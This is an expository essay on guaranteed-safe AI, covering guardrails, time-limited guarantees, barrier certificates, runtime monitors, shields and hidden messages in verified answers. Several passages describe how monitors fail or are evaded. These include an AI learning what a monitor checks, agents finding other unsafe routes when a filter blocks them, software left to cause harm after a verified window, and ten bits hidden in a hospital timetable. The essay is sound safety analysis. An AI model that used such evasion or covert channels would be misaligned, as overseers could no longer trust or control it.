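In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. They compare the method to a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could wrongly call an action safe, because the correct expert may be in the minority. Following whichever expert predicts the most harm is safe, but one very implausible theory could then block every action. The guardrail therefore considers only theories with enough support from the data.

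The guardrail ranks the theories by their current weight, which reflects their prior weight and how well they fit the data. It keeps a theory in the set if that theory's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts.

Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and they predict that an action's probability of harm is 0.1%, 0.4% and 6%, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.2%, which is below a limit of 1%. With α at 5%, the third theory is excluded, the highest remaining prediction is 0.4%, and the guardrail allows the action. With α at 0.5%, the third theory is included, and the guardrail rejects the action because 6% exceeds the limit.

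The main theorem is that if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm, for any action at any time, however the data were collected. The theorem assumes that the set of theories is countable and includes the true theory with a prior weight above zero. In the three-theory example, an α of 0.5% would give a 99% guarantee only if the true theory's prior weight were more than 50%. If that weight were one in a thousand, α would have to be below one in 100,000 for the same guarantee.

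A second theorem covers a simpler rule, which multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted probability of harm and uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. In the example, that is the first theory, so the estimate would be only 0.1%. The theorem shows that such estimates are eventually high enough if all the data are independent draws from the same distribution and no two theories are equivalent, but it doesn't give the amount of data needed. An AI system that changes its behaviour as it learns, or changes the world it acts in, usually won't produce independent draws from a single distribution.

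The theories can also differ about what counts as harm. In one, "serious harm" might mean only bodily injury, while another includes financial ruin. If both theories have enough weight, the guardrail will reject a plan that is too dangerous under either definition. This extends worst-case checking to the specification, but only for interpretations in the set.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to tampering with records. Harm might be defined as what actually happens to people in one theory, and as whatever the monitoring system records in another. No data can distinguish the two theories while the records are accurate, so both stay in the set if α is small enough. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt at it.

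The guardrail was tested on a task with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion, so high rewards were both attractive and dangerous. The true theory was one of at most 1,024 candidates. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often.

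With a high α, the guardrail's estimates of harm were usually high enough when all actions were counted, but usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 50%. A guardrail can therefore look reliable on average and still fail on the dangerous actions that an optimiser may select.

### Enlarging and refining the set

If the true world model is not in the set, these guarantees are no longer justified, and more data may not correct the error, as the epistemic traps show. Enlarging the set can bring the true model in, but fewer useful plans will then pass, as happens when a single model is loosened.

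Adding models also does little good if they all use the same variables. The engineers at the dam could add a general allowance for unknown dangers to every plan's worst-case risk. If they add 0.5 percentage points, plan B's worst case becomes 0.7% and the plan still passes, although its true risk is 20%. If they add more than 1 point, they rule out every plan. An allowance can help them choose between plans only if it is larger for plans more likely to involve unknown dangers. Cohen and Hutter's agent does something like this by treating unprecedented actions as potentially disastrous.

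Partial hypotheses are a better way to include the truth, much as a set of possible behaviours can replace a detailed model of people. Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest working with partial explanations, so that no single theory has to get everything right. However, some true hypotheses are too weak to be useful. For example, Plan B could not pass under a hypothesis that sets no limit on contamination in the drinking water.

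Proponents can answer the worry about excessive caution by refining the set with data. If tests show that the old gate works, the engineers can remove the models in which it sticks, and plan A's worst case falls from 5% to 0.1%. This works well when the engineers can safely test the uncertain part by itself, but much less well for new actions, because existing data can't rule out a model that predicts disaster only after an untried action. The pessimistic agent's safety depends on this, so more experience of familiar actions won't make it less cautious about new ones. A mentor could try new actions first, but would then bear the risk.

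Data may not help at all if the environment can change from one step to the next. In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one option paid out with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the other between 40% and 80%. An unknown process could pick new values within these ranges at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second option, which guaranteed at least 40%, and would have done so even after a long run of better results from the first. This is sensible if an opponent controls the payoffs, but wasteful if they are stable.

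Computation may be the hardest limit to overcome. Each time the AI proposes an action, the guardrail has to compute the weight of every relevant theory and search for the most cautious one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both steps, which would make the check fast enough to use, but the theorem covers only the exact calculation. They list ensuring that the agent has not learned to "find loopholes in the risk estimator" as an open problem. With an approximation, a dangerous plan could pass because the network underestimated its risk, even if the true theory was in the set and predicted the harm.

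## Guarantees with a time limit and harms that come later

The longer a guarantee has to hold, the more likely the world is to depart from the model. One way to limit this risk is to let an AI system run for a fixed period and then verify it again. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the system should shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passes the new check. ARIA's programme also aims for guarantees with a time limit. In the programme's 2024 thesis, Dalrymple calls for policies with "finite-horizon safety guarantees", along with a backup policy for when verification fails.

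A guarantee's verified horizon is the period it covers. A shorter horizon makes verification easier, partly because a sound overapproximation tends to get looser with every step. Suppose a verifier tracks the range of temperatures a machine could reach, and has to widen the range by 10% at each step to be sure of including every possibility. The range is 2.6 times as wide after 10 steps and 117 times as wide after 50. By then it will probably include forbidden temperatures, so the verifier will reject the plan even if the real machine never gets close to them.

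A model can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the situations an AI system faces to change over time, partly because using powerful AI will create new ones. In one of their examples, a self-driving car has a good safety record until human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. A time limit gives engineers a regular chance to update the model before they rely on it again.

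### Ten short windows or one long one

Dalrymple and colleagues discount confidence for model error by a factor of (1 − ε)ⁿ, so confidence falls quickly as the number of steps, n, grows. With an ε of 0.0001 per step, it is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000.

Splitting the 10,000 steps into ten windows of 1,000 doesn't change the result. The figure for each window is about 90.5%, and 0.905¹⁰ is again about 37%. Verifying the system again raises the 10,000-step figure only if it lowers ε. Suppose that after the first window, the engineers compare the model's predictions with what happened, correct the model, and reduce ε to 0.00001 for the other nine windows. The figure for all ten windows then rises to about 83%. If they instead repeat the old proof while conditions change, and ε doubles to 0.0002 after the first window, the figure falls to about 15%.

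A step may also be very short. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year, so 99% confidence over a year would require an ε of about one in three billion. Engineers would need about 300 years of operation without an error to support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone. A controller that makes one decision a day would need an ε of only about one in 36,000. In both cases, ε has to hold for the plans an optimiser selects, which may be worse than average.

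The formula is correct if ε limits the probability of an error at each step given that no earlier step had one. If ε limits only the overall probability for each step, the errors could be spread so that no two occur in the same run. The guaranteed probability of a run without errors is then 1 − nε, which is still 90% for 1,000 steps but zero for 10,000.

On the other hand, the formula can be far too pessimistic about errors that persist. If there is a 1% chance that the engineers are wrong about the strength of a pipe, and the rest of their model is right, they can be 99% confident for any number of steps. Shorter windows don't raise that confidence unless somebody tests the pipe between them.

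### A reserve that passes every daily check

A time limit creates a further problem when a decision takes effect only after the guaranteed period ends. Suppose an AI system manages a hospital's oxygen reserve, which starts at 100 units. The hospital uses 4 units a day, and the specification requires the reserve to stay at 20 or more. A delivery arrives five days after the order and refills the reserve to 100. The system tries to minimise each day's costs, and every day the verifier checks only that the reserve will stay at 20 or more until the next day.

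Ordering nothing is the cheapest plan each day, and it passes for 20 days. The reserve is then exactly 20, and no plan for day 21 can pass, because even an immediate order wouldn't arrive until day 25. Shutting down the AI doesn't help, since patients keep using oxygen. The last chance to avoid the shortage was to order at the end of day 15, for delivery at the end of day 20.

The verifier can prevent this by also checking the state in which each day ends. A state is recoverable if a trusted backup controller could still keep the system safe from there. Here, the backup controller only has to order oxygen immediately. The reserve will fall by 20 units before the delivery arrives, so if no order is already on its way, the state is recoverable only if at least 40 units are left. Day 15 ends with 40 units and day 16 would end with 36, so the plan for day 16 fails the check unless the system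 has placed an order by the end of day 15.

Checking further ahead also works if the windows overlap. If each day the verifier checks the plan for the next six days, the plan it checks at the end of day 15 has to cover day 21, so it must include an immediate order. But if the verifier approves separate blocks of six days, the third block can end on day 18 with 28 units left and no order placed, when it is too late to order more. An overlapping window has to be longer than the delay between a decision and its effect. That delay is a matter of days for the oxygen, but it could be decades for a medicine's side effects.

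### Terminal constraints and invariant sets

In control engineering, a terminal constraint is a requirement on the state in which a plan ends. It can turn a series of short proofs into a guarantee with no end date if the permitted final states form an invariant set. A set is invariant if, from every state in it, the controller has an action that keeps the system in the set, whatever else happens within the limits of the model. If the set contains no unsafe states and the system starts in it, the controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, and the verifier only has to check one step.

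The recoverable states of the oxygen reserve form such a set. Let r be the reserve and d the number of days until a delivery could arrive, which is five if the system hasn't ordered yet. A state is recoverable if

r − 4d ≥ 20.

While an order is on its way, r falls by 4 each day and d falls by 1, so the left-hand side stays the same. When the delivery arrives, r returns to 100. If no order is on its way, the controller can place one immediately. The water tank proof used the same method, in steps of one minute.

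This method needs a model that is sound for every state in the set, including states the system has never visited. It also needs facts about the backup option that stay true indefinitely. If a delivery takes six days instead of five, an order placed at the last permitted moment arrives after the reserve has fallen to 16. The engineers could allow for seven days, which would raise the threshold from 40 units to 48 and require an order by day 13. But no supplier can promise to deliver within seven days during every possible strike or flood. If the model allows deliveries to take any length of time, no level of reserve is recoverable.

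Dalrymple describes a certificate that engineers could chain together. It would prove that if condition A holds at time t₀, the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within a certain range. Two certificates can be chained if B at the end of one window implies A at the start of the next. However, their failure probabilities add up. If each weekly certificate allows a 0.01% probability of failure, the total could be about 0.5% after a year and 5% after ten years, even if the model is perfect.

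### Barrier certificates

In many systems, random disturbances make it impossible to rule out failure completely, so engineers try to limit its probability. One tool for this is a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to each state and meets these conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- B is at most b in every possible starting state.
- From any safe state, the average value of B after one more step is no higher than its current value.

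The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most b. If we stop each run of the system as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average of B over all runs starts at or below b and never rises. Since B is at least 1 in every failed run, the proportion of failed runs can't exceed b. Mathematicians call a process whose average never rises in this way a supermartingale. An example is the wealth of a gambler who plays only fair or losing games.

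For example, suppose a clinic's battery gains one unit of charge on a sunny day and loses one on a cloudy day. Each day is sunny with probability 60%, regardless of earlier weather, and the clinic loses power if the charge reaches zero. Let B be (2/3)ᵏ when the battery holds k units. The average of B then stays the same from one day to the next, because

0.6 × (2/3)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹ = (2/3)ᵏ.

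If the battery starts with 30 units, the probability that the clinic ever loses power is at most (2/3)³⁰, or about one in 190,000.

This guarantee has no time limit, but it assumes that the battery can store any amount of charge. If the battery can hold only 30 units, a sunny day adds nothing when it is full, while a cloudy day still takes one unit away. The average of B then rises by about one in a million, so the certificate is no longer valid. No other certificate can give a useful limit for all time either, because 30 cloudy days in a row will eventually happen and the clinic will lose power.

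The engineers can still limit the probability of failure over a fixed period. If the average of B rises by at most c at each step, the probability of failure within n steps is at most b + cn. For the battery, this bound is about 0.04% for one year and 0.4% for ten years. After a million days it exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) credits Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012) with using this method to extend barrier certificates to limited periods. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) derives similar bounds for systems that change continuously, including cases where engineers know only a range of possible starting states.

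Guarantees for unlimited time usually need stronger assumptions. A survey, *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), describes one method that works only if random disturbances disappear once the system reaches its resting point. A ball in a bowl meets this condition if nobody shakes the bowl after the ball settles, but the clinic doesn't, because its weather keeps changing. The method also gives no probabilistic guarantee if there is a limit to how strongly the controller can act, as there is with all real heaters, brakes and pumps.

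*Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020) reduces the problem of verifying safety over unlimited time to a limited period by proving that the probability of a later failure shrinks exponentially. For example, if the probability of any failure after T hours is at most e^(−T/10), it is below 0.005% after 100 hours, so engineers only have to examine the first 100 hours in detail. This method suits systems that become steadily less likely to fail. For systems controlled by neural networks, *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) derives both a lower and an upper bound on the probability of staying safe forever. The upper bound can show that a system will probably fail one day even if it passes every short-term check.

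All these results concern only the states in the model. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that its definition of a system implicitly assumes that the next state always belongs to the modelled set, and that this assumption might seem conservative when disturbances can be arbitrarily large. In the battery model, every state is an amount of charge. No state represents a battery on fire, so no certificate based on the model can bound the probability of a fire.

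### Harms that the model does not carry forward

A terminal constraint can prevent delayed harm only if the model includes whatever connects the decision to the harm, as the oxygen model included the delivery time. A time limit makes leaving that connection out easier to justify. If the specification covers only one week, an effect that appears in the second week isn't relevant to it, so a model can omit the effect and still meet Definition 3.1.

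Engineers could avoid this if they limited how long the AI system acts but checked its effects over a longer period. For example, a system might run for one day under a specification that covers the next ten years. But the verifier would then need a model of those ten years, which would remove much of the advantage of a short time limit.

Some harms build up too slowly for any single window to show them. Suppose an AI system irrigates a farm, and the specification sets upper and lower limits on soil moisture. The water leaves 1 kilogram of salt in each field every week, and crops start to die when a field contains 500 kilograms. The engineers measure the moisture and verify the system again each week, but the model doesn't include salt. Every certificate is valid, but the crops start to die after almost ten years.

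Comparing the model with measurements wouldn't reveal the problem, because its predictions about moisture could be accurate throughout. An invariant set wouldn't help either, because it would only let the engineers prove that moisture will stay within its limits forever, and that proof might make them less likely to test the soil for anything else. If the model recorded the total amount of salt, a terminal constraint could stop the build-up long before it reached 500 kilograms.

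People can also come to depend on a system in ways that make failures harder to recover from. Suppose a power grid's safe mode hands control to human operators, and the engineers who built the model assumed that operators can take over within ten minutes. This may be true in the first year. After several years in which the AI does almost all the work, the most experienced operators may have retired and the others may be out of practice. If a takeover now needs an hour, the grid can no longer recover from some states that the verifier classifies as recoverable. Regular drills could reveal this if the engineers update the model with the results.

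An AI system may also leave something behind when its window ends, such as software or a contract. A system that maintains a company's servers for one day could install a program that deletes important records 30 days later. No records would disappear during the verified day, and shutting the system down wouldn't remove the program. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI hardware with a provable time limit, but this would stop only the AI running on that hardware, not software it had installed elsewhere.

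A terminal constraint could require that, by the end of the day, every program the system started has stopped and every file it changed matches an approved version. This might be practical for routine server maintenance. It would be much less useful for a system that designs bridges or medicines, because the purpose of that work is to produce something that lasts. The engineers would have to verify the long-term effects of the bridge or medicine itself.

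### When an optimiser gains by postponing harm

Whether an optimiser favours delayed harm depends on how the task measures success. In the oxygen example, the system gains by delaying orders because each order adds to that day's costs, while the shortage comes after the window ends.

The time limit can create a reason to postpone harm. Suppose an AI system plans maintenance for a chemical plant over 30 days and could save £15,000 by leaving a worn pump in place. The model predicts that the pump will fail dangerously on day 25, so the verifier rejects this plan. The system then finds that £500 of lubricant would keep the pump going until day 35. The new plan passes and still saves £14,500. It is the nearest unblocked strategy, because it is almost the same as the forbidden plan but the failure now falls just outside the period that the specification covers. Since the model already includes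 wear, the engineers could block the new plan by requiring the pump to be in good condition at the end of the 30 days.

The irrigation system has no such reason to put salt in the soil. If salty and fresh water cost the same, it is indifferent between them. If it chose at random each week, salt would build up half as fast, and the crops would start to die after about 19 years. But if salty water is even slightly cheaper, the system will choose it every week.

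A longer-term measure of success would reduce this incentive, but only if later losses still count enough. Many planning methods discount later gains and losses. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, a loss in 100 days counts for about 37% of its size, and a loss in a year for less than 3%. A system using this factor would accept a loss of £1,000 in a year to save £30 today.

One advantage of short tasks is that a system has no reason to gather resources for later use if nothing after the task counts towards success. But it may still benefit from giving away something that people will need later. For example, a system that has to fill the oxygen reserve this week might sign a ten-year exclusive contract with a supplier in exchange for faster delivery. A hostile system whose goals extend beyond its task could also use one window to prepare for the next.

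### Are short guarantees useful?

Dickson argues that engineers will at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour, and only "over short periods of time". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reads this as an objection that such short guarantees would be too impractical to be useful. Ammann accepts that how long a guarantee can last is an open question, but replies that even fairly short ones could help a lot.

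Ammann points out that a shorter plan is easier to verify but gives the verifier less time before it must approve the next one. Suppose that verifying a one-hour plan takes 10 minutes and verifying a ten-hour plan takes 20 hours. The verifier could keep up with one-hour plans but not with ten-hour plans. If every check takes at least 2 minutes, it couldn't keep up with one-minute plans either. Ammann adds that the verifier may have to show only that the system stays recoverable over the next two steps, with a backup controller ready to take over.

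This reply is strong when a decision's effects appear quickly and there is a reliable way to restore safety. In an electricity grid, for example, a mismatch between supply and demand affects the frequency within seconds, so a guarantee lasting a few minutes can cover much of a single decision's effect on the grid's stability. But a two-step check is enough only if somebody has already shown that the backup controller works from every state that counts as recoverable. That claim isn't limited to a few minutes, and it may depend on things that change over the years, like suppliers' delivery times and operators' skills.

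Dickson's complaint is stronger when the effects of a decision take a long time to appear. A series of one-week guarantees can't show that a medicine will be safe for twenty years unless the model correctly links something measurable in the first week to the medicine's later effects. Ammann concludes that restricting guarantees to short horizons "would not be particularly detrimental" to the usefulness of guaranteed-safe AI, and lists electrical grids, supply chains and research and development among its suitable uses. This conclusion is easier to accept for the second-by-second control of a grid than for research and development, where the most important effects of a decision may appear years after the guarantee expires.

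## Runtime monitors and backup controllers

When a safety guarantee relies on a backup controller, engineers use a runtime monitor, a program that checks the system while it operates, to determine when the backup takes over. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes monitors as a second line of defence against gaps in the world model. The monitor compares sensor readings with what the world model allows and, if they disagree, switches the system to a more cautious policy. For the table-tennis robot, whose rubber simulation has no certified error bound, Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect when real shots depart from the simulation.

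### The simplex architecture

The best-known design is the simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. An advanced controller does the task and may be a neural network that nobody can verify. A simpler, verified backup controller can bring the system to safety. A monitor applies a switching rule at every step to choose between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

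The monitor has to act before the machine reaches danger, because heavy machines can't stop instantly. Suppose a driverless lorry in a quarry is heading for a cliff edge at 10 m/s. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 5 m/s². The controllers issue a new command every half-second, and the backup brakes as hard as it can.

If the advanced controller proposes full acceleration, the lorry will cover 5.25 metres in the next half-second and reach 11 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another 12.1 metres, so the monitor allows the command only if the edge is more than 17.35 metres away. Holding a steady speed needs only 15 metres. At 16 metres from the edge, the monitor would let the lorry hold its speed but not accelerate. If the advanced controller tried to accelerate, the backup would take over and stop the lorry within 10 metres.

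The monitor only has to check whether the lorry is in a recoverable state, not whether its route is sensible. This makes the specification much shorter, but somebody still has to list what the backup must prevent. If the list contains only the cliff edge, the lorry may crush a water pipe because it can still stop before the edge, even though stopping won't repair the pipe.

The backup must also work from every state that the switching rule counts as recoverable. Suppose rain reduces the lorry's braking from 5 to 3 metres per second squared. The monitor, which is still set for dry ground, lets the lorry hold its speed when it is slightly more than 15 metres from the edge. Half a second later, the lorry has about 10 metres left and needs 16.7 to stop. The advanced controller could also weaken the brakes. If hard braking at every bend shortens the journey, an optimiser will tend to brake hard,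 and the brakes may overheat. A model that leaves out brake temperature would not show that the backup was getting weaker.

### Backup plans instead of a verified backup

A verified backup controller can be hard to build, especially for systems with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for one. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) Their design checks each plan that the backup produces instead of verifying the backup in advance. It always keeps one safe plan in storage and repeats these steps:

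1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and continues with its own commands for reaching safety.
3. A decision module uses the model to check that the plan keeps the system safe forever, whatever disturbances the model allows. After the plan's last command, the system repeats that command indefinitely.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
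5. The system carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The safety proof is short. The system starts with a safe plan, and only another safe plan can replace it. After the system carries out one command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, as long as the model is sound and the decision module accepts only safe plans. A slow check is also safe, because the system can follow the stored plan while it waits.

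The two-step check that Ammann describes suits a system with a verified backup. In Mehmood and colleagues' version, the advanced controller contributes only one command to each plan, but the decision module must establish that the whole plan is safe for all time. It can do this with a terminal constraint, such as requiring each plan to end with the car parked at the roadside.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that started in a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The advanced controller sent every aircraft straight through the centre. The backup used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the original system let two come within 175 feet of each other; anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With a required separation of 1,500 feet, the black-box design kept them at least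 1,602 feet apart. It also guided 15 aircraft across the circle in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, with a smallest separation of 1,500.5 feet.

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the smallest separation was 5,342 feet under the original system and 1,600 feet under the black-box design. Mehmood and colleagues regard the smaller separation as an advantage because the aircraft could fly closer to their intended routes. The result also shows how a monitor can let a system use up a safety margin it would otherwise have kept. The smaller margin is acceptable if the model is accurate, and it was accurate in this experiment because the same simulation served as both the model and the aircraft.

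The initial stored plan was for each aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever. Mehmood and colleagues do not list fuel among the variables in their aircraft model, so this plan is permanently safe in the model. A real aircraft could follow it only until it ran low on fuel.

### Monitors derived from a proof

Engineers who write a monitor by hand may check the wrong things. For example, checking that the water in a tank is below its limit reveals a problem only after the limit has been broken. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives the checks from the safety proof instead. Platzer (2019) explains in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a proof alone is not enough, since renaming a file containing a verified model of a bouncing ball to "car" would not make any car safer.

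ModelPlex starts with a model that engineers have proved safe. It works out which changes the model allows between one observation and the next, and turns them into arithmetic conditions that a computer can check quickly. If the system starts in a permitted state and every observed change passes the check, the model allows the whole run, so the safety proof covers it. If a command fails the check, a safe default replaces it. If the physical response fails the check, the system switches to its fallback.

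For the bouncing ball, the model assumes that no energy is lost, and engineers prove that the ball never rises above its starting height. One of the derived checks is that the speed after a bounce equals the speed before it:

v⁺ = −v

Here v is the velocity just before the bounce, and v⁺ the velocity just after. Suppose a real ball lands at 4 metres per second and leaves the ground at 3. The monitor raises an alarm, although the ball is in no danger of rising too high. Platzer notes that all real balls violate this monitor, because the assumption is unrealistic. A looser model, in which the ball may lose any amount of energy, would still support the proof, and its monitor would not raise the alarm.

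In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues tested monitors of this kind on a simulated car. The car had to follow a planned path to within a metre and meet speed limits at set points. One monitor checked the controller's commands, and another checked whether the car moved as a simplified model of its physics predicted. They tried several automatic controllers and human drivers on three tracks. One automatic controller failed to complete the fastest track, but there were no safety violations.

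The automatic controller with the fewest failures overall broke the command check at most 1% of the time. It broke the physics check 4% of the time on a track with tight turns, 8% on a rectangular track and 66% on the fast track. A controller that drove the rectangular track twice as fast broke the physics check more often, 14% of the time.

When the physics check fails, the car brakes, but Bohrer and colleagues say that the strong guarantee then needs extra assumptions. On the fast track, the full proof therefore covered only about a third of the best controller's driving. For the rest of that drive, the absence of violations is encouraging test evidence, but it isn't proof. The monitors also take the planned path as given, so they would help the car stay on course even if a planner sent it through a crowded square.

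### Shields for systems that learn

Reinforcement learning makes a backup especially useful, because a system that learns by trial and error will try some bad actions. Shielding removes those actions before the system can take them. Engineers start with all the states that the specification allows, and delete any state from which every available action might lead outside the set. They repeat this until nothing more needs deleting. The result, W, is an invariant set like the recoverable states of the oxygen reserve. In state s, the shield permits action a only if

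every state that could follow s after a is in W.

Suppose a warehouse robot must never run out of charge away from its charger, and it uses one unit of charge per time step, even when standing still. A state is in W if the robot has at least as many units as the number of steps it needs to reach the charger. With 4 units and 3 steps to go, the robot may wait, because 3 units will still get it back. It may not move away, because it would then have 3 units and 4 steps to go. The robot may take any action that keeps it in W.

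The shield works from the start of training, but the robot still looks for the most rewarding behaviour the shield permits. If its reward depends on parcels moved per hour, it may learn to throw them, since the shield checks only charge. Platzer describes two related methods he developed with Fulton. One puts a learning system inside a verified sandbox built on ModelPlex, and the other steers a system back towards safety when it leaves the situations its model describes well.

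### Blocking actions and finishing tasks

Developers now put similar filters around language-model agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents, and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature enforcement method. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. However, the guarantees covered only single steps or short periods, and no system offered a formally grounded guarantee for whole tasks.

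The survey describes a study that used τ-Bench, a benchmark for agents that handle transactions. A filter stopped 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished under 5% of their tasks both correctly and without breaking a safety rule. When the filter blocked one unsafe action, the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". The agents' behavior looks much like the nearest unblocked strategy, and it occurred when they were only trying to finish their tasks.

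A filter that catches 94% of unsafe actions may protect a whole task poorly. If an agent makes ten unsafe attempts and the filter catches each one independently, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through. A sound shield would stop all ten, provided that the model and the specification covered them. But the agent might still not finish the task, either because no safe route existed or because it kept proposing forbidden actions. Mehmood and colleagues simulated 12 robots crossing a circle. The decision module rejected the advanced controller's proposals ten times, but every robot still reached its target without a collision because safe alternatives existed and a controller could find them.

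The τ-Bench result needs caution because it comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs independent replication. They give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty. The 5% figure also reflects more than the losses from blocking, because some tasks would have failed or been unsafe without any filter.

### How monitors fail

A monitor can check the model only against measurements. In the water tank example, the heater adds at most 2°C a minute and each thermometer reading may be wrong by up to 1°C, so a monitor could raise an alarm whenever the reading rises by more than 4°C in a minute. This would catch some faulty heaters, but not the thermometer coming loose and hanging in cool air, which makes the reading drop sharply and then stay low. The proof didn't need a limit on how fast the water can cool, so the model has none and allows both the drop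 and the low readings.

The engineers could add a limit on cooling while the valve is shut, or fit a second thermometer. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state. A monitor can allow for an imprecise reading if the engineers know how large the error might be. But it can't detect a harm that affects only variables nobody measures, as with the arsenic below the dam.

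An alarm can also come too late. Suppose the water is at 45°C and a fault makes the heater add 8°C in a minute. The next reading reveals the fault, but the water is already at 53°C. ModelPlex can reduce this risk by checking in advance whether the next state might be unsafe if the system departs from the model by a limited amount. The original rule turns the heater on only below 46°C, which keeps the water below 49°C after a minute of heating. If the heater might add 8°C, the controller would have to wait for a reading below 41°C to keep the water below 49°C. A fault larger than the engineers allowed for could still push the water past the limit before the monitor detected it.

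The fallback may not be safe when the system needs it. If a monitor signals that the model may be wrong, any proof that relied on that model may no longer hold, including the proof that the backup works. In the quarry, the first clear sign of wet ground might be that the lorry brakes more slowly than expected, so the engineers would learn only then that their stopping distance was wrong. A backup that relies on fewer assumptions helps, such as a barrier strong enough to stop the lorry even if its brakes don't work.

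Some tasks have no good fallback once they have started. If a monitor stops an agent that has paid half of a company's staff, the other half go unpaid. If the agent has sent a DNA sequence to a customer, shutting it down won't bring the sequence back. For such tasks, the monitor has to check each irreversible step before the agent takes it, when there is no observed result to compare with the model.

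False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that checks a machine every second, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each time, will raise about 315 false alarms a year. If real faults happen once a year, operators may start ignoring alarms or switch the monitor off. They could loosen the model to reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss more real faults. A capable AI system might also learn what the monitor checks and avoid triggering it while still causing harm.

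### Would a real guarantee make monitoring pointless?

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This fits the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, in which Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification but complains that many papers claim too much for it.

The guarantee applies only if the real system matches the model, and the monitor tests whether it does. ModelPlex derives this test from the proof, so the test checks exactly the condition the guarantee depends on. ARIA's 2026 thesis presents monitoring as an additional layer of defence.

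This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but Hatfield-Dodds's concern about wording still holds. People who hear that a system is "guaranteed safe" may not realise that the guarantee can lapse while the system is running, as it did for much of the simulated car's fast drive. Another commenter, who works on guaranteed-safe AI, sees the approach as one imperfect layer among several and therefore calls its name a misnomer.

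The monitor also tests only part of the condition. It can show that the model has failed during a run, but a long run without alarms doesn't show that the model is right about actions the system hasn't yet tried. The monitor doesn't test the specification either, so it won't raise an alarm while the tank's controller flushes warm water into the stream.

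## What a verified answer can still convey

Even if the specification and the world model have no gaps, more than one answer may pass the verifier. The AI system then chooses which one people receive, and it could use that choice to send a message or to favour a goal that nobody asked for.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes some critics' fear that a highly intelligent AI could hide dangerous effects in verified solutions. It treats this as a worry about steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

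### Ten bits in a timetable

Suppose a hospital has ten operating theatres, each with one operation in the morning and one in the afternoon. The specification accepts either order in each theatre, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 schedules pass. By choosing among them, the system could send up to 10 bits of information to a person or another AI that knew how to interpret the schedule, and the schedule would look ordinary to everyone else.

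The system can also use this freedom without sending a message. If one of the two patients in each theatre has private insurance, and morning patients tend to go home sooner, the system could put the insured patients first every day, and each schedule would still pass. If people object to the pattern, the specification has a gap that they couldn't find by checking any single schedule.

In general, if N answers pass and the system may also decline to answer, it has N + 1 options. One reply can then carry at most

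log₂(N + 1) bits.

For the 1,024 schedules, this is barely more than 10.

### Proving that only one answer passes

Ammann would fix this by requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. N is then 1, so the system can only give that answer or decline, and the formula gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

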